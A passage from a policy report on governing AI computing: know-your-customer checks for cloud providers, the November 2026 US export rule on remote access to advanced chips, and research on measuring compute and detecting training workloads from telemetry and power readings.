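Cato also doubts that the questions would identify malicious customers. A security tester working for a hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might type the same request, and the gang member would lie about the reason. Honest customers would describe their unpatched weaknesses in their answers, and anyone who stole the records would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists who knew a company was logging their questions for possible government review might stop asking them, or move to foreign or open-weight models. Cato does accept checks in narrow cases, such as when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable system.

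The speech objection applies much less to a GPU cloud, which does not normally see prompts, than to a model provider or a managed model service. The privacy and cost objections still apply, because a datacentre provider would also have to collect, check and protect sensitive business information.

Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that checks limited to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing would place almost no privacy burden on consumers. This seems right for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. The customers are large or well-funded companies that have already told their banks who owns them, and there are too few of them to generate more reports than investigators can handle. A person who asks a chatbot about computer security is not the datacentre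 provider's customer and would not have to answer any questions.

### Misuse that needs little computing

The reply is much weaker for small but dangerous jobs. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield acknowledge that controls on computing are poorly suited to specialised models that need little of it. As an example of a capable small model, they cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it took fewer than 10^23 operations, around a hundredth of the computing used to train GPT-4. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 100 chips could do that much computing in about a month. A threshold low enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many start-ups and university laboratories, and most of Cato's objections about cost and privacy would apply again.

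Someone may need only one rented machine to misuse an open-weight model, for example to write fraudulent emails, and no practical computing threshold would single out that customer. Egan and Heim leave misuse that needs little computing to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known groups and cooperation between government and industry.

They also suggest combining their scheme with the federal one, with light checks for everybody and full checks for the largest customers. Supporters of the light checks would have to argue that the questions were modest, since they could not say that almost everyone was exempt. That argument is reasonable for the 2024 proposal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security believed many providers already collected the information it listed. Verifying foreign customers and protecting the records would still cost money, especially for small providers.

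Light checks would have some benefits for jobs of any size. Interconnected argues that a regulator would want to know if a terrorist organisation ran even a tiny job on an American company's AI chips. Screening customers' names could reveal this if the organisation used its own name or a known front. After a fraud or a cyberattack, payment details and login addresses could help the police find a suspect. But a first-time fraudster with a real passport and a plausible story would probably pass the check.

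## Limits on renting out chips under export law

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It gave datacentre providers outside the United States an immediate legal reason to find out which of their customers belong to Chinese companies. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

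The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on sending sensitive goods abroad. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips at a foreign datacentre if companies from China and certain other countries can use more computing power there than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

### How renting stayed outside the controls

Export controls developed around goods. A company may need a licence to send an item abroad (an export), send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or change its user or use within a foreign country (a transfer in-country). A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet never receives the chip. BIS used to advise that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote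 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this advice widely cited.

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The restriction also covers such a company's foreign subsidiaries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). But the rule did not expressly address whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, which an article in the National Law Review (2026) attributes largely to datacentres built to serve Chinese customers, and probably also to smuggling.

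The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled both advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every country, with an exception for 18 allies and caps for many others. A separate exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year. (TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's power.) Datacentre companies could apply for a general authorisation to build in many places. BIS redesigned these authorisations because one company might own the building, another guard it and a third own the chips.

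The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. BIS also warned of possible penalties for letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration then imposed many of the same checks through individual deals and licences. For example, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip sales to certain Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

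In January 2026 BIS made know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of selling some chips to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a policy of refusing licences for these chips with case-by-case review. The recipient had to show that its security procedures were good enough, and a third party in the United States had to test the product's performance. Exporters also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. They had to verify limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights. The duties of a company selling to a datacentre in Malaysia were much less clear.

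The November rule followed political pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese companies from datacentres in Southeast Asia. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Department of Commerce had been late to restrict exports to it. Although BIS is part of the Department of Commerce, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

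### Who needs a licence

Suppose a GPU cloud in Malaysia owns 5,000 H100 chips and wants to rent 900 of them to a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai. The rule covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled US chips. Exporters can usually ignore a small share of US parts in a foreign product, but this exemption does not apply if they know of the prohibited use.

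The Singaporean company is a restricted customer because of its parent. Section 744.24 applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

A chip seller needs a licence if it knows when shipping the chips that they are going to a datacentre that provides or will provide this much computing to restricted customers. The datacentre provider may need one even if it received its chips lawfully years ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this applies to whoever possesses the equipment, including a company that took no part in the original export. The Malaysian GPU cloud would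 therefore need a licence before giving the Singaporean company access.

BIS decides applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies. US-headquartered providers are not exempt when they operate datacentres abroad. A colocation landlord seems less exposed than its tenants, since it neither owns the chips nor rents them out. It still cannot safely ignore the rule, because WilmerHale reads the rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it.

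### Working out the threshold

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips a provider makes available to restricted customers. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a provider can make up to 757 H100s available without exceeding the limit.

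Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, as the National Law Review's calculations show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

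This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let a single buyer import each year, and WilmerHale calls it notably low.

The limit applies to how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the customer uses them. If 757 H100s each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, they perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. A training run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which 10,000 such chips could finish in 100 days, would take the 757 chips more than three and a half years. But in four days they could perform 10^23 operations, more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2. The threshold therefore seriously impedes training the largest models, but leaves customers almost free to train small, specialised ones.

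### Linked datacentres and indirect customers

A provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a restricted customer's chips between two connected sites. The threshold applies to the customer's total access across "linked datacentres", meaning sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. If the Singaporean company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 at a linked site in Thailand, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the provider needs a licence.

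The rule is less clear when two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 chips each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it does not settle whether a provider must combine the chips rented by separate restricted customers. A cautious provider would probably do so, because exceeding the threshold without a licence could cut off its future supply of chips.

BIS also wants to stop restricted companies from renting through others. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that this includes computing rented to a customer that trains models for such a company, helps train them or provides models to it. The customer can be from an unrestricted country. For example, a French model provider might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia from a GPU cloud, run its model on them and sell access to a bank in Shanghai. The GPU cloud has no contract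 with the bank, but it may need a licence if it knows about the arrangement.

In such cases, it is hard to say how much computing the bank has access to, because it might send only a few thousand prompts a day to machines that also serve other customers. The GPU cloud normally can't see those prompts, so it would have to ask the model provider for information about its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to rewrite contracts at both levels to get this information.

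### When a datacentre will not answer

Export law has long defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. The November rule adds a presumption that makes it risky not to know. A chip seller must obtain information about the foreign datacentre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. This must include whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the datacentre's customers. According to the National Law Review, BIS included ownership and control to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

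If the datacentre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. A provider that does not know who owns its customers could therefore be unable to buy chips, even if none of those customers is Chinese.

According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), a seller shipping without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need authorisation from BIS, and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance. The warning could matter because the seller may be a large American company with export lawyers and the recipient a new GPU cloud with a few dozen staff.

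### Existing customers and recommender systems

Datacentres that already served restricted companies when the rule came into force have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. Providers must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so they depend on how quickly BIS decides. Providers that continue without a licence risk future export restrictions.

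This part of the rule applies to datacentres that provide a "significant" amount of computing, a word the rule does not define. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold, but notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. A provider renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company therefore cannot be sure it is within the law.

The rule excludes datacentres that give restricted companies computing only for a "commercial recommender system". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that such a system can have no purpose or use beyond sorting and recommending what a business offers its users. A Chinese online shop could use rented chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but not to write the descriptions of the shoes. Anyone relying on the exclusion must file a report with BIS.

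A GPU cloud's records would not reliably show whether a customer spent part of each night training a language model, so the provider cannot easily check this. In most cases the report will rely on the customer's own statement, perhaps with a contract term that lets the provider end the service if the statement is false.

Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted to banned users. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which other law firms' summaries of the rule do not mention.

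### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers disagree about how much of this BIS had the power to do. Formally, the rule controls exports, reexports and transfers of chips. But when the chips stay where they are and only the customer changes, a licence for the "transfer" is in effect a licence to sell a service. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly allows this. BIS maintains that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", a phrase quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

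The duties on chip sellers look easier to defend than those on a provider that has lawfully owned its chips for years, because sending a chip from the United States to Malaysia is an export by any definition.

BIS's critics can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover access through the cloud. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. As of 18 November 2026, the bill had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

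Legislation may be an easier route to tougher controls. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to put stricter chip export controls into the annual defence bill. A clear statute would settle the question of authority for future rentals, but not necessarily for past ones.

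BIS also claims that some past rentals were already illegal. In the introduction to the November rule, it argues that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China has always applied even when the Chinese company did not receive the chips itself, if it bought them through someone else or was the main remote user of the datacentre, with more than 50% of its computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

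The 2023 control and the newer section 744.24 can cover different arrangements. If a datacentre has 1,000 H100s and one Chinese company uses 600 of them, the datacentre may have a problem under the 2023 control because the company is its main user, but those 600 chips total only 9.5 million TPP. If a datacentre has 10,000 H100s and the company uses 1,000, its share is only 10%, but those chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the datacentre needs a licence under section 744.24.

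Nvidia told datacentre operators in early November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator that followed this instruction might satisfy the older control but still far exceed the new threshold.

BIS can reasonably argue from the word "for", since the operator of a datacentre built almost entirely for one Chinese tenant could be said to buy the chips for that tenant. But BIS had told the public that providing computing was not subject to the regulations, and companies made contracts on that basis. The National Law Review expects many companies in China and Southeast Asia to be surprised that the ban had supposedly applied since 2023.

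### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, is meant to help enforce export law by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

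The US chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) objected to compulsory on-chip mechanisms, calling them untested and potentially infeasible and warning that they could damage trust in American chips. Other governments may choose simpler measures. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that datacentres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

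A location check would help against smuggling, because somebody would notice if a chip sold to a datacentre in Malaysia were moved to Shenzhen. It would not detect a company in Shenzhen renting that chip to train a model, because the chip would still be where its owner said it would be. For that, BIS would continue to depend on the datacentre's customer records.

### What the rule does for AI safety

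BIS says it aims to keep certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US national security. If the rule works, those actors will find it harder to train and run the most capable models, including models for military use or cyberattacks. The safety benefit is much larger if the main danger comes from companies in the restricted countries than if it comes from careless or malicious developers anywhere.

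The rule sets no standard for how a model behaves. A Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly needs the same licence as one that does no testing. A reckless developer in France can rent 100,000 chips in Norway without a licence under section 744.24, as long as it does not work for a restricted company. Someone in Brazil can use a Chinese open-weight model on rented chips, because the restriction depends on who receives the computing, not who trained the model.

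Section 744.24 also does not cover datacentres in the United States because, as the National Law Review points out, a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia might still try to rent them in Virginia, although other US restrictions could apply to that customer. BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers would have covered American datacentres.

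The November rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. That control would have treated the weights of the most advanced closed models as sensitive technology, so that export law protected finished models as well as the chips used to make them. BIS never enforced it, so the practical loss is small for now.

The rule could still be useful for safety measures unrelated to China. To comply, foreign datacentre providers must count the chips available to each customer, trace who owns the customer and, in some cases, ask what the customer does for others. The resulting records resemble those Heim and colleagues proposed. Investigators could use them to trace a dangerous system after an incident if they had the legal power to obtain them.

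Licences could also carry safety conditions. BIS looked at buyers' security procedures under the January 2026 rule, and it could require a datacentre to protect its tenants' model weights in return for a licence to serve restricted companies. Requiring those companies to test their models for dangerous abilities would be a much bigger step. The datacentre would hold the licence but would normally have no access to the model, so BIS would need the model provider's cooperation to check whether anyone had run the tests.

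## Measuring and classifying large computing jobs

The US export rule of November 2026 depends on how many chips a customer can use. Rules aimed at the most capable models usually depend on how much computing was used to train one model, which is harder for a datacentre provider to establish. The provider has to estimate how many operations the customer performed (compute accounting) and then find out whether the customer used them for training (workload classification). Providers could do the accounting today, mostly from their billing records. Researchers have made good progress on classification, but almost entirely on machines with one to eight chips.

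### Compute accounting

The size of a job in FLOP is:

number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips run below their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If a developer achieves 40% of the peak, or about 396 trillion operations a second, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,500 H100s to finish in that time, and a run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,250.

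A GPU cloud provider knows from its bills how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it has to assume or measure the share of peak speed at which the chips ran. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which assumes a typical share, from an empirical one, which uses telemetry on how busy each chip was. Over 90 days, 30,000 H100s perform 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed and 1.15 × 10^26 at 50%, so a provider that assumed 40% could miss a run above a threshold of 10^26.

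The number format can matter even more. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer training entirely in the 8-bit format, at the same share of peak speed, would need only about 16,250 chips. Published estimates also differ. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% of peak speed, whereas the formula gives about 38,000 if the peak is 989 trillion operations per second. Their figure would fit a peak of roughly 630 trillion. A government that wanted comparable reports would have to tell providers which speeds to assume.

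Even a rough estimate can rule out most customers. If a customer could not have performed 10^26 operations even with every chip running at full speed, it cannot have carried out a training run of that size on those machines, and the provider does not need to ask what it was doing. Heim and colleagues expect that only a small number of any provider's customers would remain.

A colocation landlord has to rely mainly on electricity readings. These are a poor measure of computing because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, then calculated how much undeclared computing a power meter might fail to rule out if the operator was dishonest.

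In the worst case, the limit on undeclared work was 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work might use a faster format. The limit fell to about 6% of the chip's capacity when the inspector had much more information and could rerun the declared work under the same conditions. An honest tenant's electricity use still gives the landlord a rough idea of its computing, but the landlord could not use this evidence to prove that a tenant had stayed below a threshold.

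### The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on providers of such models. The since-revoked Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same threshold.

Lawmakers use these numbers as a crude proxy for a model's capabilities because a developer can calculate the size of a training run from the chips it has booked, before there is a model to test.

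Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Regulators could partly check these figures against a datacentre provider's records. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, but its bills show that it rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The mismatch would not by itself prove the report false, because the developer may have used the rest on experiments or on serving customers, but it would give a regulator good reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

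### The US reporting proposal of 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) called for quarterly reports covering the past three months and any plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

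Under the proposed rule, developers would have reported to BIS on their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and the results of safety tests. Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* notes that the tests would have covered whether a model could assist cyberattacks or help non-experts develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14110, which the rule was meant to carry out, required much less from cluster owners, who had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

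A datacentre provider would therefore have reported on its own machines and not on its customers' work. BIS could have compared these reports with those from developers, for example by asking who was using a very large cluster when no developer had declared a training run there. The explanation would often have been innocent, since companies also need large clusters to run popular models.

The order's initial threshold for clusters was high, at 10^20 operations a second, which SB 1047 also used. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold, three times as many as a developer needs to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues noted that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models.

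BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. The agency argued that the armed forces' suppliers would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know whether those models were available, reliable and secure. This argument supports requiring a report on a model's weaknesses better than it supports a general scheme for preventing harm to the public. BIS had already tested the questions in a compulsory survey of developers in January 2024.

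BIS took comments until 11 October 2024, three and a half months before the order was revoked. BIS never completed the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised.

### Why thresholds weaken

A developer can split a training run between datacentre providers. Using several at once is inefficient, but the developer can instead train with one for a while, then copy the unfinished weights to another and continue there. If four providers each host a quarter of a 10^26-operation run, each records only 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

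Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of computing as well as the total. In this example, each provider would see about 32,500 H100s working for 22 or 23 days. Each provider's total is below 10^26, but few customers ever use so many chips at once, and a provider could ask what the customer was training and where the training had started. Speed alone would not reveal a run that a developer spread over many months on fewer chips. To detect that, somebody would have to combine the records of several providers and the developer's own datacentres, which no provider can do alone.

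Thresholds on training also miss much of the computing that makes a model useful. A company can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers and can cost far less than training the large model did. Ansari lists both among the ways to get around a compute threshold.

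A developer can improve a model's results without more training by using more computing on each question. For instance, the developer could have the model attempt a hard problem 100 times and select the best attempt. This takes roughly 100 times as much computing per answer, none of which counts towards the size of the training run. A datacentre provider would see the extra use but would have no reason to connect it with a rule about training.

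The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls as developers find better methods. If it halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. The model would be just as capable and dangerous but would no longer have to be reported under a threshold of 10^26.

Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the leading models when a law is passed will soon cover many others. Researchers cited by Ansari have recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for making them automatically.

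Raising the threshold would exempt developers whose models have become ordinary, but it would also exempt more of the models that better methods have allowed developers to train with less computing power. A regulator can't solve both problems by choosing a different number. The regulator can still use the threshold to decide which developers to question first, provided it has another way to find dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

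### How training differs from other work

Compute accounting cannot distinguish training from inference, but the two leave different traces because training involves an extra step. Both run the model forwards, and training then works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it.

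The power draw of a large training run also rises and falls regularly, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to combine their results before starting the next round. Each round typically takes about a second, and power draw falls by roughly 30% during the pause. A chatbot service has a less regular pattern, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

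Researchers can train a program called a classifier to recognise these patterns. They run jobs of known types and record the readings, and the classifier finds the combinations of readings that distinguish one type from another. They then test it on recordings not used in training. Heim and colleagues described classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in 2022 on data from a university computing centre. They doubted that the result would carry over to commercial datacentres, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

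### Experiments on small machines

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used much more varied hardware. They took nine readings every second with a tool built into Nvidia's chips. The readings covered how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting them did not noticeably slow the job, and none revealed the customer's code or data.

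Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training a model. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Half a minute of readings was enough, and five seconds worked almost as well.

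The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of chip out of the training examples and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised jobs was at least 99.4%, whichever type they left out. Results were much worse when the examples came from only one type, especially when they trained the classifier on a consumer chip and tested it on a datacentre chip. A provider would therefore want examples from many types of chip, but might not need to rebuild the classifier whenever it bought a new type.

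Telemetry is only as trustworthy as the software that reports it. This is a small problem for a cloud provider monitoring its customers with software it controls, but a serious one for a regulator checking a company that owns the machines, because the company could supply false readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, classified a chip's work without relying on the chip's own reports. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models or did one of 25 other things, including idling. Their classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Weight updates were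 especially easy to recognise because the chip drew noticeably less power while moving the weights in and out of memory.

An outside sensor should also work when confidential computing hides the chip's detailed telemetry from the provider. However, it may reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure, its weights or the text a user had typed, so a provider that installed such sensors would have to guard the recordings closely. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, so a slower sensor might be enough and reveal less.

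### Checking what a customer has declared

A provider could instead ask each large customer to declare its work and then look for activity that did not match the declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 chip running a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current and gave a detector examples only of the declared activities, which were reading prompts, generating replies and standing idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training. In a continuous test, it also detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds.

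The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated replies for less than half an hour. The detector raised no false alarms while the chip was generating replies, but Kimpson calculates that, because the test was so short, the true rate could be as high as six an hour. That would be far too many for a provider with thousands of busy chips.

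An alarm means only that the work was unlike the declaration. When the chip did ordinary scientific calculations that nobody had declared, the detector raised an alarm almost all the time. It also flagged declared work that was missing from its examples. The same work could also look different from day to day. With a few minutes of examples from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the reply generation on other days. Kimpson recommends recording the examples over several sessions, under the supervision of whoever will rely on them. A customer that serves many models and changes them often would have to keep repeating this.

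Deliberately disguising computing jobs made detection less reliable in several classification experiments, sometimes much less reliable, so a provider should not treat a result that raises no suspicion as proof that a customer is honest.

### From eight chips to thousands

The largest machine in any of these three experiments had eight chips. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take more than 4,000 such machines working together. Results from one machine may not apply to a large run, which depends heavily on the network and makes every chip wait for the slowest one. Overheating, faulty parts and congestion can change the speed of the whole run for hours.

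Larger scale could also make detection easier. A single chip doesn't wait for other chips, so it lacks the regular pause that distinguishes a large run. When researchers trained a model on one A100, the rhythm of training changed the chip's power draw by only about 0.4%. Thousands of chips pausing together should produce a much larger swing, which might be visible in a whole building's power supply.

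Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested that idea by simulating a datacentre where one large job used most of the power and eight smaller ones ran in the background. Their method searched five minutes of power readings for a rhythm of about one cycle per second and followed it if it sped up or slowed down. When the operator was not trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of large training runs and gave a false alarm in 1% of the cases where the main job was inference. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

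This would be especially valuable to a colocation landlord, but the evidence is still weak. Kimpson et al. had no measurements from a real cluster, because companies keep such data to themselves. They took the pattern of training from published studies, but designed the pattern of inference themselves and have not compared it with real readings. The 1% figure also does not include false alarms from harmless work that has a regular rhythm, such as running a model over a large batch of documents.

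The large cloud companies are in the best position to test automatic job classification on clusters of thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues found that providers often already collect readings from whole clusters to improve their services, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. A provider that also trains its own models could label the readings from those jobs with certainty, and several providers could pool their readings. Until someone publishes such a test, a law requiring providers to classify customers' jobs automatically would rely on a method that nobody has shown to work at that scale.

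### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs in a year, of which 20 are training runs large enough to report, and assume for now that none of the others involves training. A classifier that performs as well as Rahman and Tajdari's would catch 98.9% of the 20, or about 20. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,980, or about 305. Only about 20 of the roughly 325 flags (6%) would be correct. If each flag took one employee a working day to investigate, the work would take more than a year.

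In practice the result would be worse, because the classifier detects training of any kind, including a student fine-tuning a small model for an afternoon or a hospital teaching a program to read X-rays. If 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are small training runs like these, the classifier will flag about 1,978 of them. Those flags will be correct, but they won't help a provider find reportable runs.

The provider can avoid most of this by first filtering jobs by size. Its billing records show which jobs could have reached the threshold. Suppose there are 60 of them, consisting of the 20 reportable training runs and 40 large inference services or simulations. The classifier will still catch all or nearly all of the training runs, but it will wrongly flag only about one of the other 40 jobs.

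| Jobs the provider classifies | Reportable runs | Small training runs | Other jobs | Flags | Reportable runs among the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, if none of the rest is training | 20 | 0 | 9,980 | 325 | About 20 (6%) |
| All 10,000, including small training runs | 20 | 2,000 | 7,980 | 2,242 | About 20 (1%) |
| Only the 60 largest | 20 | 0 | 40 | 21 | About 20 (94%) |

These calculations treat each job as a single test, but Rahman and Tajdari calculated their error rates for 30-second stretches of readings. A 90-day job contains 259,200 such stretches. At a false alarm rate of 3.06%, an ordinary inference service running for that long would set off nearly 8,000 alarms. A provider would have to combine the results, for example by acting only if the classifier flagged most of a day's readings. In their simulation of a datacentre's power supply, Kimpson and colleagues combined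 24 hours of results in a more careful statistical test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that included no large training run.

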